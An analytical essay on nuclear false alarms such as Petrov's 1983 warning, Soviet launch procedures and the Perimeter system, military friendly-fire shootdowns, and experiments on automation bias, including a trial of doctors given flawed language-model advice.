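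Petrov telephoned the duty officer at headquarters and reported a malfunction. In some retellings he kept the alarm to himself, and the BBC opens its article by saying that he decided not to report it, then quotes his account of the call. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. He felt sure it was a false alarm only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. The army reprimanded him a few days later for mistakes in the logbook, and he came to believe that the investigators had wanted a scapegoat for faulty equipment.

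### The case against "saved the world"

WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) quotes an interview in which Jeffrey Lewis gave the popular version of the story. In his view, protocol required Petrov to report an attack, and the result should have been "the great nuclear war of 1983". But Podvig argues on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that a report from Petrov would almost certainly not have led to a launch.

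Podvig explains that the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, especially when it counted more than one missile. If so, Petrov could advise his superiors that the alarm was false but could not keep it from them. Petrov's later account lends this some support, since it suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. But *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list of incidents on GlobalSecurity.org, says that no false warning went out to the higher command posts. Podvig says only that the alarm "appears" to have gone all the way up, and nobody has published a log that would settle the question.

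At least three layers of command also stood above Petrov's centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. The evidence does not justify that certainty for the first few minutes, when none of them had a better sensor than Petrov did. But if the attack had been real, the radars should have been tracking five missiles after about 15 minutes, so their failure to detect any would have started to suggest a false alarm.

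Podvig's best argument is that Soviet leaders would not have launched on the warning alone, even if everyone had believed it. Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. Before then, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one.

### What a confirmed alarm might have done

Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision mattered. He grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov didn't know either. Chatham House gives Petrov's judgement more weight and thinks the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation. The two accounts are closer than their conclusions suggest, because Chatham House also accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning, and elsewhere describes the danger as a possible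 preliminary command.

There are still reasons to doubt that the Soviet leadership would have waited calmly. Colonel General Yesin, who worked at missile force headquarters that autumn, recalled in interviews for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that in exercises the senior leadership took about three minutes to decide. Missile officers' greatest fear was that the general secretary would take too long. Yesin was mainly describing an attack by American Pershing missiles from Europe, which could arrive in six to eight minutes but which the United States had not yet deployed in September. He also said he could only speculate about what Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, would have done. His account shows that leaders rehearsed deciding quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to wait, though they may have been rehearsing the preliminary command.

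Andropov already feared a surprise attack. As head of the KGB in 1981, he had made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" Western preparations for one, according to a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard after mistaking it for an American reconnaissance plane. The pilot reported its flashing lights, but nobody on the ground stopped the attack. Several layers of command do not guarantee that someone will catch a mistake, although a nuclear launch would have needed approval from much higher up.

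Petrov thought his colleagues would have confirmed the alarm because they were professional soldiers who had learned to obey, while he had a civilian education. An incident from the mid-1970s suggests he may have underrated them. A technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty Soviet missile command centres. Only one obeyed, while officers at the others decided the order was a mistake and ignored the standard procedure.

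Petrov made a good decision that he could not verify, and it probably ended the alarm sooner. There is no good evidence that he alone kept a software error from causing a nuclear war. Popular accounts have begun to change, and in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, Korducki (2025) credits him only with helping to prevent one.

### Other Soviet alarms

A simulated attack set off a real alarm in the Soviet Union on 13 January 1978, almost two years before a similar accident at NORAD in November 1979. The commander of a radar site near Irkutsk wanted to show a senior Communist Party official how the system worked, so he ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before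 the supposed impact. The accounts describe a computer in the wrong mode and do not mention a tape, although writers sometimes call this the Soviet "training tape" accident.

This case helps in judging what might have happened in 1983. A false attack reached the top of the Soviet system and lasted until minutes before the expected impact, but Podvig found no sign that anyone began the procedure for retaliation. The alarm was in some ways easier to dismiss than the 1983 one, though, because the officers at the radar site knew they had started a demonstration.

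A similar mistake followed in March 1979. Operators were testing a reserve computer with the simulated path of an American missile, and put it into combat mode without receiving confirmation that the simulation was off. Podvig describes the incident more briefly but agrees that the system processed the trajectory as real.

For some other alarms, the only source here is the GlobalSecurity.org list, which reads like a rough machine translation. In one entry, which is at least specific enough to be plausible, the Irkutsk radar detected a Chinese test missile on 30 July 1978 that was going to land in China, and the computer announced an attack on the Soviet Union. It corrected itself after 25 seconds. To save memory, programmers had stored a simplified border that did not match the real one. The list also includes a 1984 false alert that supposedly made Soviet naval forces prepare for war and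 Japanese and American forces respond. According to the list, that story is very poorly attested, and it is best treated as a rumour.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it, and by all indications the system raised an alarm. The rocket was much larger than any launched from Andøya before, and on radar it resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine.

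Norway's foreign ministry had warned neighbouring countries in letters sent on 21 December 1994, which gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. The Russian radar had worked properly, but the letter most likely never reached its operators. Another part of the Russian government should have passed the information on, though nobody has established where the letter was lost.

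Petrov's reasoning about small attacks would not have helped much here, because Russian officials considered whether a single missile might be meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger strike, according to Chatham House. At least two of Russia's Oko satellites had the American missile fields in view, but they could not detect submarine launches, so the lack of a warning from them did not rule out a Trident missile.

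President Boris Yeltsin announced the day after the launch that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for talking to military leaders and authorising the preliminary command. Many accounts say he opened it within minutes of the launch, but Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. That evidence does not settle the matter, because part of it is a private message to Podvig from the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair.

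The first news reports were unreliable too. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defences in the region. Even if Yeltsin opened the briefcase, no account of the incident suggests that he or the generals issued the preliminary command.

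## How automatic were the nuclear launch systems?

Podvig argues that Soviet leaders would not have launched on the September 1983 warning because their rule was to wait for nuclear explosions. If they could launch on a warning alone, or had left the decision to a machine, a false alarm from a computer was far more dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from former Soviet officials, who contradict each other on both points.

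### The Soviet sequence

Gennady Khromov worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons programmes, from the 1960s. He handwrote notes in a copy of Podvig's reference book on Russian nuclear forces, correcting its American terms, and Podvig later published two of them on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Those two notes and Podvig's (2026) summary in *Is the Dead Hand back?* describe four steps.

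1. Satellites or radars report an attack, and the leadership uses the time before impact to decide what to do.
2. The leadership can issue a preliminary command. This raises the readiness of the forces and makes a launch physically possible, presumably by removing some safety locks. It also lets the military retaliate without further instructions under certain conditions.
3. Command posts wait. Nobody can give the launch order until nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
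4. The central command post sends the order. If it has gone silent and officers elsewhere have confirmed the explosions, a reserve command post can send the order instead.

A false alarm could take the system as far as the second step but no further. Podvig thinks the system could probably have handled even a real but accidental launch of a few missiles without firing back. When a reader asked whether a general secretary could have skipped the preliminary command and demanded an immediate launch, Podvig said no, and added that the general secretary did not have sole authority anyway.

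Khromov said the main option was to retaliate after the attack had ended, because this gave leaders more time and was easier on the equipment. A costly programme in the early 1980s later added the option to launch under attack. Engineers hardened new missiles against nearby nuclear blasts and gave one of them, the R-36M2, a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud.

### Could the Soviet Union launch on warning?

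Khromov said that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for control systems in the Strategic Rocket Forces, said his main objective had been a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected", and that he believed his side had achieved it. His interview is one of dozens that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, held with former Soviet and American officials. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published the interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.

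According to Korobushin, the Soviet Union would not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had established the incoming missiles' path, about 14 minutes before impact. He said an order took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site, and the Soviet missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. If the leaders spent ten of the 14 minutes deciding, they could still launch almost three minutes before impact.

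Part of the disagreement between Korobushin and Khromov is about the meaning of a Russian term they both used, "retaliatory-meeting strike". Khromov used it for a launch after some warheads had already landed, and had a separate term for launching before that. Igor Illarionov, an aide to the defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, used it for missiles launched in time to escape destruction, which could describe either case. It is also possible that Korobushin was describing what the equipment could do and Khromov what the rules allowed.

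Other witnesses make the two harder to reconcile. Andrian Danilevich, who wrote strategy for the General Staff, recalled the idea of firing within five or ten minutes of a warning. He said officers thought this problematic because things like flocks of geese caused false warnings, so they created a procedure involving several people. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, maintained that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not trust their systems to survive an attack and respond. Marshal Akhromeev, a former Chief of the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that leaders would take so long to decide whether to pre-empt that the country would be "stuck with a responsive strike".

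Politicians seem to have been less keen than generals. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed launch on warning and forbade people even to discuss it. Danilevich watched a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to authorise retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said that political leaders took part in no other nuclear exercise up to 1990. If he was right, generals probably made the three-minute decisions that Yesin remembered from exercises in 1983, so those decisions are poor evidence of what Andropov would have done.

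Russia's practice today is uncertain too. Podvig concedes that President Putin has described something that looks like launch on warning, but doubts that it reflects a real change, because better radars and satellites have not altered the geography that leaves Russian leaders so little time.

### What Perimeter added

Waiting for explosions before retaliating makes sense only if someone can still give the order afterwards. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the rocket forces' science committee, calculated that after an all-out attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. Two research institutes estimated 6 and 10 per cent. The attack would cut missiles off as well as damage them, because a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. Danilevich said the military first worked on preventing unauthorised launches, then turned to "the opposite question" of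 how to guarantee a launch.

Perimeter was one of several answers. A Wired article quoted in The National Interest's *Dead Hand* describes it as lying "semi-dormant until switched on by a high official in a crisis". In Podvig's account, the preliminary command switched it on. Sensors then checked for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected these signs, the next check was whether the bunker still had contact with the General Staff. If it did, the crew waited for orders, because somebody with authority was presumably alive. If contact was lost, the authority to launch passed to the few officers on duty in the bunker.

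Those officers would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters and sat in silos that could withstand more than twice as much blast pressure as ordinary Soviet missile silos. As the rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast the launch order. Any surviving silo missiles would then launch without any action by their crews, so this last stage was automatic even when people controlled all the earlier ones. Later versions of the command rockets could also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

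Sources give different dates for Perimeter. In his doctoral thesis on the same interviews, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) concluded that the command rockets were very probably in place by the mid-to-late 1970s. A radio interview on KPBS (2009) dated Perimeter's construction to 1984. The sources may be dating different parts or versions of the system.

### Did anyone build a version without people?

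Some people use the name "Dead Hand" for Perimeter as a whole, and others use it only for an automatic trigger that would have launched the command rockets with no crew. Four of the BDM witnesses spoke about that trigger.

| Witness | Position | What he told Hines |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists, with "no need for anyone to push a button", but "the system is not on" except in a crisis |
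| Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff adviser on strategy | "This idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice" |
| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Communist Party Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | Leaders could "unblock" the system, after which sensors would fire the command rockets |
| Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of a missile research institute | He designed it, Akhromeev rejected it, and it "was never realized" |

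Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Akhromeev had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice. But months earlier, Korobushin had told Hines that the trigger existed, and Hines recalled that he did so "somewhat spontaneously and with anger". Either Surikov or Korobushin was wrong, or they were talking about different things.

The witnesses are split two against two, but Korobushin and Kataev are not independent. Hines interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. Hines and his colleagues generally tried to interview people separately because they knew that one person's memory could influence another's. Kataev's most definite statement on dates, that something was "definitely operational by the early 1980s", was also a response to a question about the missiles, not the trigger.

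The denials have weaknesses too. Hines taped Danilevich's interview, while the records of the other three are based on notes. But the tape is unclear where Danilevich seems to say that nobody was carrying out the idea. Earlier in the interview, he had described a missile that launched after seismic readings showed a massive strike, which sounds like the trigger. When Hines suggested that somebody had to push a button in the American equivalent, Danilevich agreed. Surikov had the best technical knowledge of the design, but he may not have learned what the military did with his work after turning it down.

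Valery Yarynich, a rocket forces colonel who had worked on Soviet launch communications, began to speak publicly about Perimeter in the 1990s. He said the duty crew made the final decision, after the leadership had switched the system on, sensors had detected explosions, and contact with the General Staff had been lost. An account quoted by Daily Kos (2009) agrees with him and says Soviet planners also drew up a version without the crew but abandoned it because they thought it too risky. This source is second-hand and adds little weight.

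Hines concluded that designers probably took the trigger beyond basic research, possibly as far as testing a prototype, but he found it "not clear" that anyone had fully deployed and activated it. Podvig writes that the system could already run in automatic mode in the 1980s. But he also cites a Soviet document whose author complained that officials were paying too little attention to a proposal for using that mode, which indicates that they were not using it at the time. The proposal itself called for switching to automatic only in a "threatening period". An automatic mode that existed but stayed off would fit much of this testimony, though not Surikov's.

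### The system today

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had rebuilt Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on procurement records from 2018 to 2024, which list more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Yesina (2026) reported in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that Jeffrey Lewis saw the rebuilding as a sign that Russia was worried about growing American capabilities.

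Podvig accepts that the upgrade happened but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever deactivated the system. His evidence is a poster on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. He considers the bunker one of many reserve command posts and an ordinary precaution for a nuclear power. The procurement records show construction, which fits either account, so the poster makes Podvig's case the stronger one.

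Victor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system can now work in both "automated" mode, with an operator, and "automatic" mode, without one. No public evidence shows which mode Russia would use in a crisis. Podvig doubts that the mode matters much at this point in the chain, because an officer in the mountain with orders to turn a key when a red light comes on may differ little from a wire connecting the light to the lock. He worries more about automation in assessing the warning and issuing the preliminary command.

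Podvig's comparison probably understates what a crew can do. Officers who see the red light might also know about an earthquake that morning or engineers working on the telephone lines, and they can refuse, whereas a circuit would carry out every order. Podvig cites Yarynich's account of a mistaken preliminary command, apparently the mid-1970s order that nearly every command centre ignored.

### Did Perimeter make a mistaken launch less likely?

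Perimeter made it less risky for a leader to doubt a warning, because he could still retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. Yarynich argued that it therefore discouraged hasty launches, since generals pressing for one would have a weaker case if retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed. Podvig makes a similar point about the whole Soviet launch sequence, which did not require leaders to do anything irreversible until they had reliable confirmation of an attack.

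The argument works only if leaders believe that retaliation is guaranteed. Danilevich said planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Of the three estimates of how much could be launched after an all-out attack, only the most optimistic reached a tenth, and Kalashnikov's was a fifth of that. Command rockets were supposed to raise these figures, but in 1993 Kalashnikov still thought better central control had not made much difference. If Surikov was right about what well-informed leaders believed, those leaders had little reason to feel they could wait.

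The military also kept funding faster launches, seeking missiles that were ready in a minute and could fly through nuclear explosions. This suggests that assured retaliation had not removed the pressure to launch quickly. Khromov would answer that being able to launch quickly or retaliate later left an attacker less sure of success. But forces that can launch quickly also let an anxious leader do so. No known record shows a Soviet leader holding back during a warning because he trusted Perimeter, and if its builders finished only in 1984, it could not have reassured Andropov during the 1983 alarm.

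Switching the system on creates a risk of accident. Hines's team asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might trigger it, and he replied that it was off. Keeping it off limits how often an accident could happen, but his answer doesn't show how well the sensors would perform during a crisis, when the system would be on. Checking for light, radiation, shock and pressure together is a good safeguard, since an earthquake produces only one of them. The check on communications is weaker, because contact can fail for many reasons and is more likely to fail when everyone is on alert.

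An automatic system with perfect sensors could still launch against the leaders' wishes. Suppose that a handful of American warheads hit remote bases and a power failure cut the bunker off from Moscow. Every launch condition would be met, yet the leaders would be alive and might not want a full-scale war. The Soviet Union publicly threatened to answer a single nuclear strike with everything it had, but Danilevich admitted that in reality "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". A crew in the bunker could at least keep trying to reach the leaders, whereas the automatic trigger would have launched without waiting for their decision.

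Even if Perimeter was kept secret from Americans, it could buy time for a Soviet leader who knew about it. But it could not discourage the United States from planning to kill the leadership if American planners had never heard of it. Korobushin said that Perimeter would have made the American targeting policy of 1980 futile, but the officials who wrote that policy could not take this into account. The account on Daily Kos calls the secrecy "a dangerous mistake". Those who proposed automatic mode seem to have recognised the problem, since Podvig presumes that the proposal involved telling the adversary when the system was on.

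### The American counterparts

Danilevich insisted that the Soviet Union had only copied the United States. "Well, you had such a system," he told Hines. He meant the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which put radio transmitters on a few Minuteman missiles from the late 1960s until 1991. In a war, the missiles would have broadcast launch orders to American forces. The important difference is that the American crews who received the orders still had to authenticate them and turn their keys, while the Soviet rocket could launch silo missiles directly.

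The United States relied more on keeping a person with authority alive. From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command always had an aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air, with a general on board who could take over if the headquarters in Nebraska was destroyed. From the late 1960s, crews on such aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. Soviet officers found this alarming. Korobushin believed that the aircraft carried a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, and he saw the aircraft as one sign that the United States was preparing to strike first. His belief is not good evidence that the recording existed, but it shows how an adversary can interpret a precaution against surprise attack as preparation for a first strike.

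A general in an aircraft also needed permission to act. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him, and his successors kept versions of them. These instructions dealt with the same problem as the Soviet preliminary command, and in both cases leaders gave permission before they knew all the facts. Eisenhower's instructions were always in force and relied on a commander's judgement, while the Soviet permission normally came only after a warning and depended on physical evidence of explosions. The Soviet arrangement was safer against a false alarm in peacetime, but the American one left more room for judgement after a real attack.

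American planners also wanted to be able to launch quickly. Burr and Savranskaya describe the war plan for 1962, which had 16 options for different amounts of warning. The first was to launch the alert force immediately, and the last allowed 28 hours to launch everything.

Bruce Blair, an analyst and former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that this emphasis on speed had undermined the checking of warnings. Neither side's command system was likely to survive a large attack, so both militaries came to depend on launching before it arrived. NORAD therefore had only about three minutes to make a first judgement of whether an attack was real, and the president had only a few more to choose a response. Crews rehearsed the procedure until it became routine. Formally, people had to confirm the attack and the president had to decide how to respond,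 but Blair thought they would mostly be carrying out a drill timed on the assumption that they would confirm the attack and retaliate.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 only partly support Blair's argument. Officers still doubted their screens despite the planning for quick launch. But by the time NORAD gave its formal "no" on 3 June 1980, a missile from a nearby submarine could have landed. SAC's response three days later was the kind of drill Blair had in mind, because controllers followed their instructions even though they had good reason to distrust the display.

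## Which conditions let people catch a false alarm, and what happens without them?

Strategic Air Command's alert of 6 June 1980 did no harm, because crews could shut their engines down and officers elsewhere were judging the warning. If the attack had been real and everyone had hesitated, the United States would still have had its submarines to retaliate with. Together, the nuclear alarms suggest seven conditions that help people catch a false alarm.

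1. Independent evidence. In Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, a computer scientist's review of the American alarms, the chance of satellites and radars both raising a false alarm at once is very small in normal times.
2. Time to check before the supposed impact.
3. A sense of what a real attack would look like. Petrov expected a massive strike and saw five missiles.
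4. A body that judges the warning, separate from the one that responds.
5. First steps that can be reversed. An unsure commander can do something useful without committing to retaliation.
6. Operators free to call an alarm false, even when a checklist points the other way.
7. Forces that survive waiting, so that doubting a true warning does not cost a country its ability to answer.

Separating the job of judging whether an attack is real from the job of responding to it has official support but little research behind it. In 1980 four Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning, and the officials Senators Hart and Goldwater spoke to wanted a single commander, with SAC an obvious candidate. The senators agreed that one commander should manage the equipment, but they advised keeping the two jobs apart because both would come at a moment of extreme pressure and require different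 judgements. Nobody they asked disagreed. The senators admitted that there was little or no formal study of the question and called their conclusion "intuitive". The June alarms give it some support, because SAC, which stood to lose its bombers, acted on the display while NORAD was reporting that no sensor had detected anything.

The table applies the list to five alarms. Several entries are judgement calls.

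| Condition | Oct 1979 | Nov 1979 | 3 June 1980 | Sept 1983 | Jan 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Time to check | Very little | Yes | Yes | Some | Little |
| Sense of a real attack | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Reversible first steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to call it false | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
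| Forces that survive waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

The entries for freedom are "partly" because of written instructions. SAC's controllers had to alert the crews whatever they believed, and Petrov was supposed to rely on the computer. The Soviet and Russian entries in the last row are disputed because former officials disagreed about how much would survive an attack.

People caught the November alarm even though it didn't look false, and Petrov caught his without independent evidence, so neither a suspicious appearance nor independent evidence is strictly necessary. Separate judges and reversible first steps were present, or probably present, every time. They therefore seem important, but we cannot learn from these alarms what happens without them. The best evidence on that comes from smaller weapons, whose crews have fired by mistake.

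### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American missile battery that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air crowded with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged with some 41,000 coalition flights.

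The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be heading straight for the Patriot crew. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

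Almost every condition on the list was missing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The same few people judged the threat and responded to it. They had reason to think that waiting would kill them, but the inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

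The criteria also counted a missing reply as a sign that an aircraft was hostile. Military aircraft carry a device, known as identification friend or foe, that answers a coded radio query. The Tornado's device did not answer because of a fault, most likely a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler version of the query that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew did not know whether the Tornado's device was working, whereas American officers in November 1979 knew that the sensors reporting nothing were working.

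Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. US Central Command's summary, in a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database, says instead that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he led the Army's later study of the human errors, but he was writing 14 years afterwards.

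If he is right, the commanders wrongly thought the step they had added was reversible. Starting a bomber's engines in 1980 brought it closer to take-off but did not make it take off. Bringing a Patriot launcher to ready was just as harmless in one mode, but in the other it was in effect an order to fire. The officer either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in.

Patriot crews engaged all nine real missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but it found that design a poor match for a war with so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control. An Army briefing in July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot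 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had already recommended running the system manually.

The Air Force went further after the F/A-18 was shot down and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Someone outside the battery then had to judge whether a threat was real before the crew could fire. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a check, and that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles, so nobody found out what harm the extra check would have done.

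### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) starts with the crew's failure to realign their unit with north after moving it, which made every target appear 107 degrees away from its true direction. An airliner climbing out of Tehran's airport therefore looked like something approaching the city from the south-west.

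The operator noticed it at 02:43:56 Universal Time and tried to report it to the air defence coordination centre 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. The operator heard nothing back and fired 20 seconds after trying to report it. A second missile followed half a minute later.

Good evidence that the aircraft was an airliner was available elsewhere. It was on its normal path and its identification signals were working. The coordination centre had cleared the flight about 20 minutes earlier, and Janes (2020) points out that the centre might have recognised the alignment error if it had received the message. Iran also had a sensible rule that an operator who could not reach the centre must not fire. In Perimeter, by contrast, lost contact helped to give a crew the authority to launch. But the Iranian rule was only an instruction, and the launcher still worked when the operator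 ignored it.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) disputes the emphasis on one operator. Its forensic team thought the missile unit was probably misaligned, but that this should not have been enough to bring down an airliner. Senior officials had put missile units on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open, and the unit had been operating for six hours without anyone correcting the error. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team adds that the unit's immediate superiors should have noticed so large an error and that the unit should not have been working in isolation.

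Canada lost 55 citizens and relied partly on classified intelligence, so its report is neither neutral nor easy to check. It is still more convincing than Iran's on whether one person was to blame, because Iran's own investigators described failures in an alignment procedure, a communications link and a firing rule on the same morning. However, the Canadian team had no information contradicting Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval.

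### When the machine was right

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US Navy, compared what the crew remembered with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code.

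The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. One operator reported a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After someone labelled the track an F-14, the crew interpreted later information to fit that label. Fogarty thought that stress and expectation had made some of them unconsciously distort the data.

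The ship therefore had correct evidence and several minutes to use it. But its large displays did not show altitude, which operators had to read from smaller screens. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark but still fired. He did not need agreement from anyone outside the ship. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, later said he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

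The case also shows a weakness in judging an alarm by what people expect an attack to look like. Petrov's expectations helped him because the alarm did not fit them. The Vincennes crew had intelligence about F-14s at Bandar Abbas and were already in a fight, so they expected an attacking fighter.

This is stronger evidence for better automation of sensing and display than for automatic firing. Aegis measured the altitude correctly but did not identify the aircraft, so a fully automatic ship might still have fired. Patriot's software did classify aircraft, and it misidentified a descending Tornado as a missile.

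American crews have continued to make such errors. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and narrowly missed another. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew was expecting cruise missiles from the Houthis in Yemen, and the sailors on watch did not know that their identification system was failing. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The Navy's investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to him as a whole did not support the decision to fire. He had taken over air defence for a group of ships, but his own ship had sailed with them on only seven of the previous 45 days. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026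 through what the military called "incorrect targeting".

### Experiments on automation bias

Officers rejected the computer's warning in every nuclear alarm in the table. In laboratories, people are often much more trusting.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a separate computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to mention, compared with 97 per cent among students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

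Professional pilots did no better with a false alarm. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots in a simulator an engine fire warning that no other instrument supported. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. This is a reason to be cautious about any account of a false alarm that rests on memory alone.

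The largest study in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. Horowitz also co-wrote *Out of the Loop Again*, which makes the case for nuclear automation. He and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then measured how often they changed their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make an operator worse at catching errors than no course at all. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

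A smaller medical trial suggests that training doesn't fully protect people from errors in automated advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice available from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

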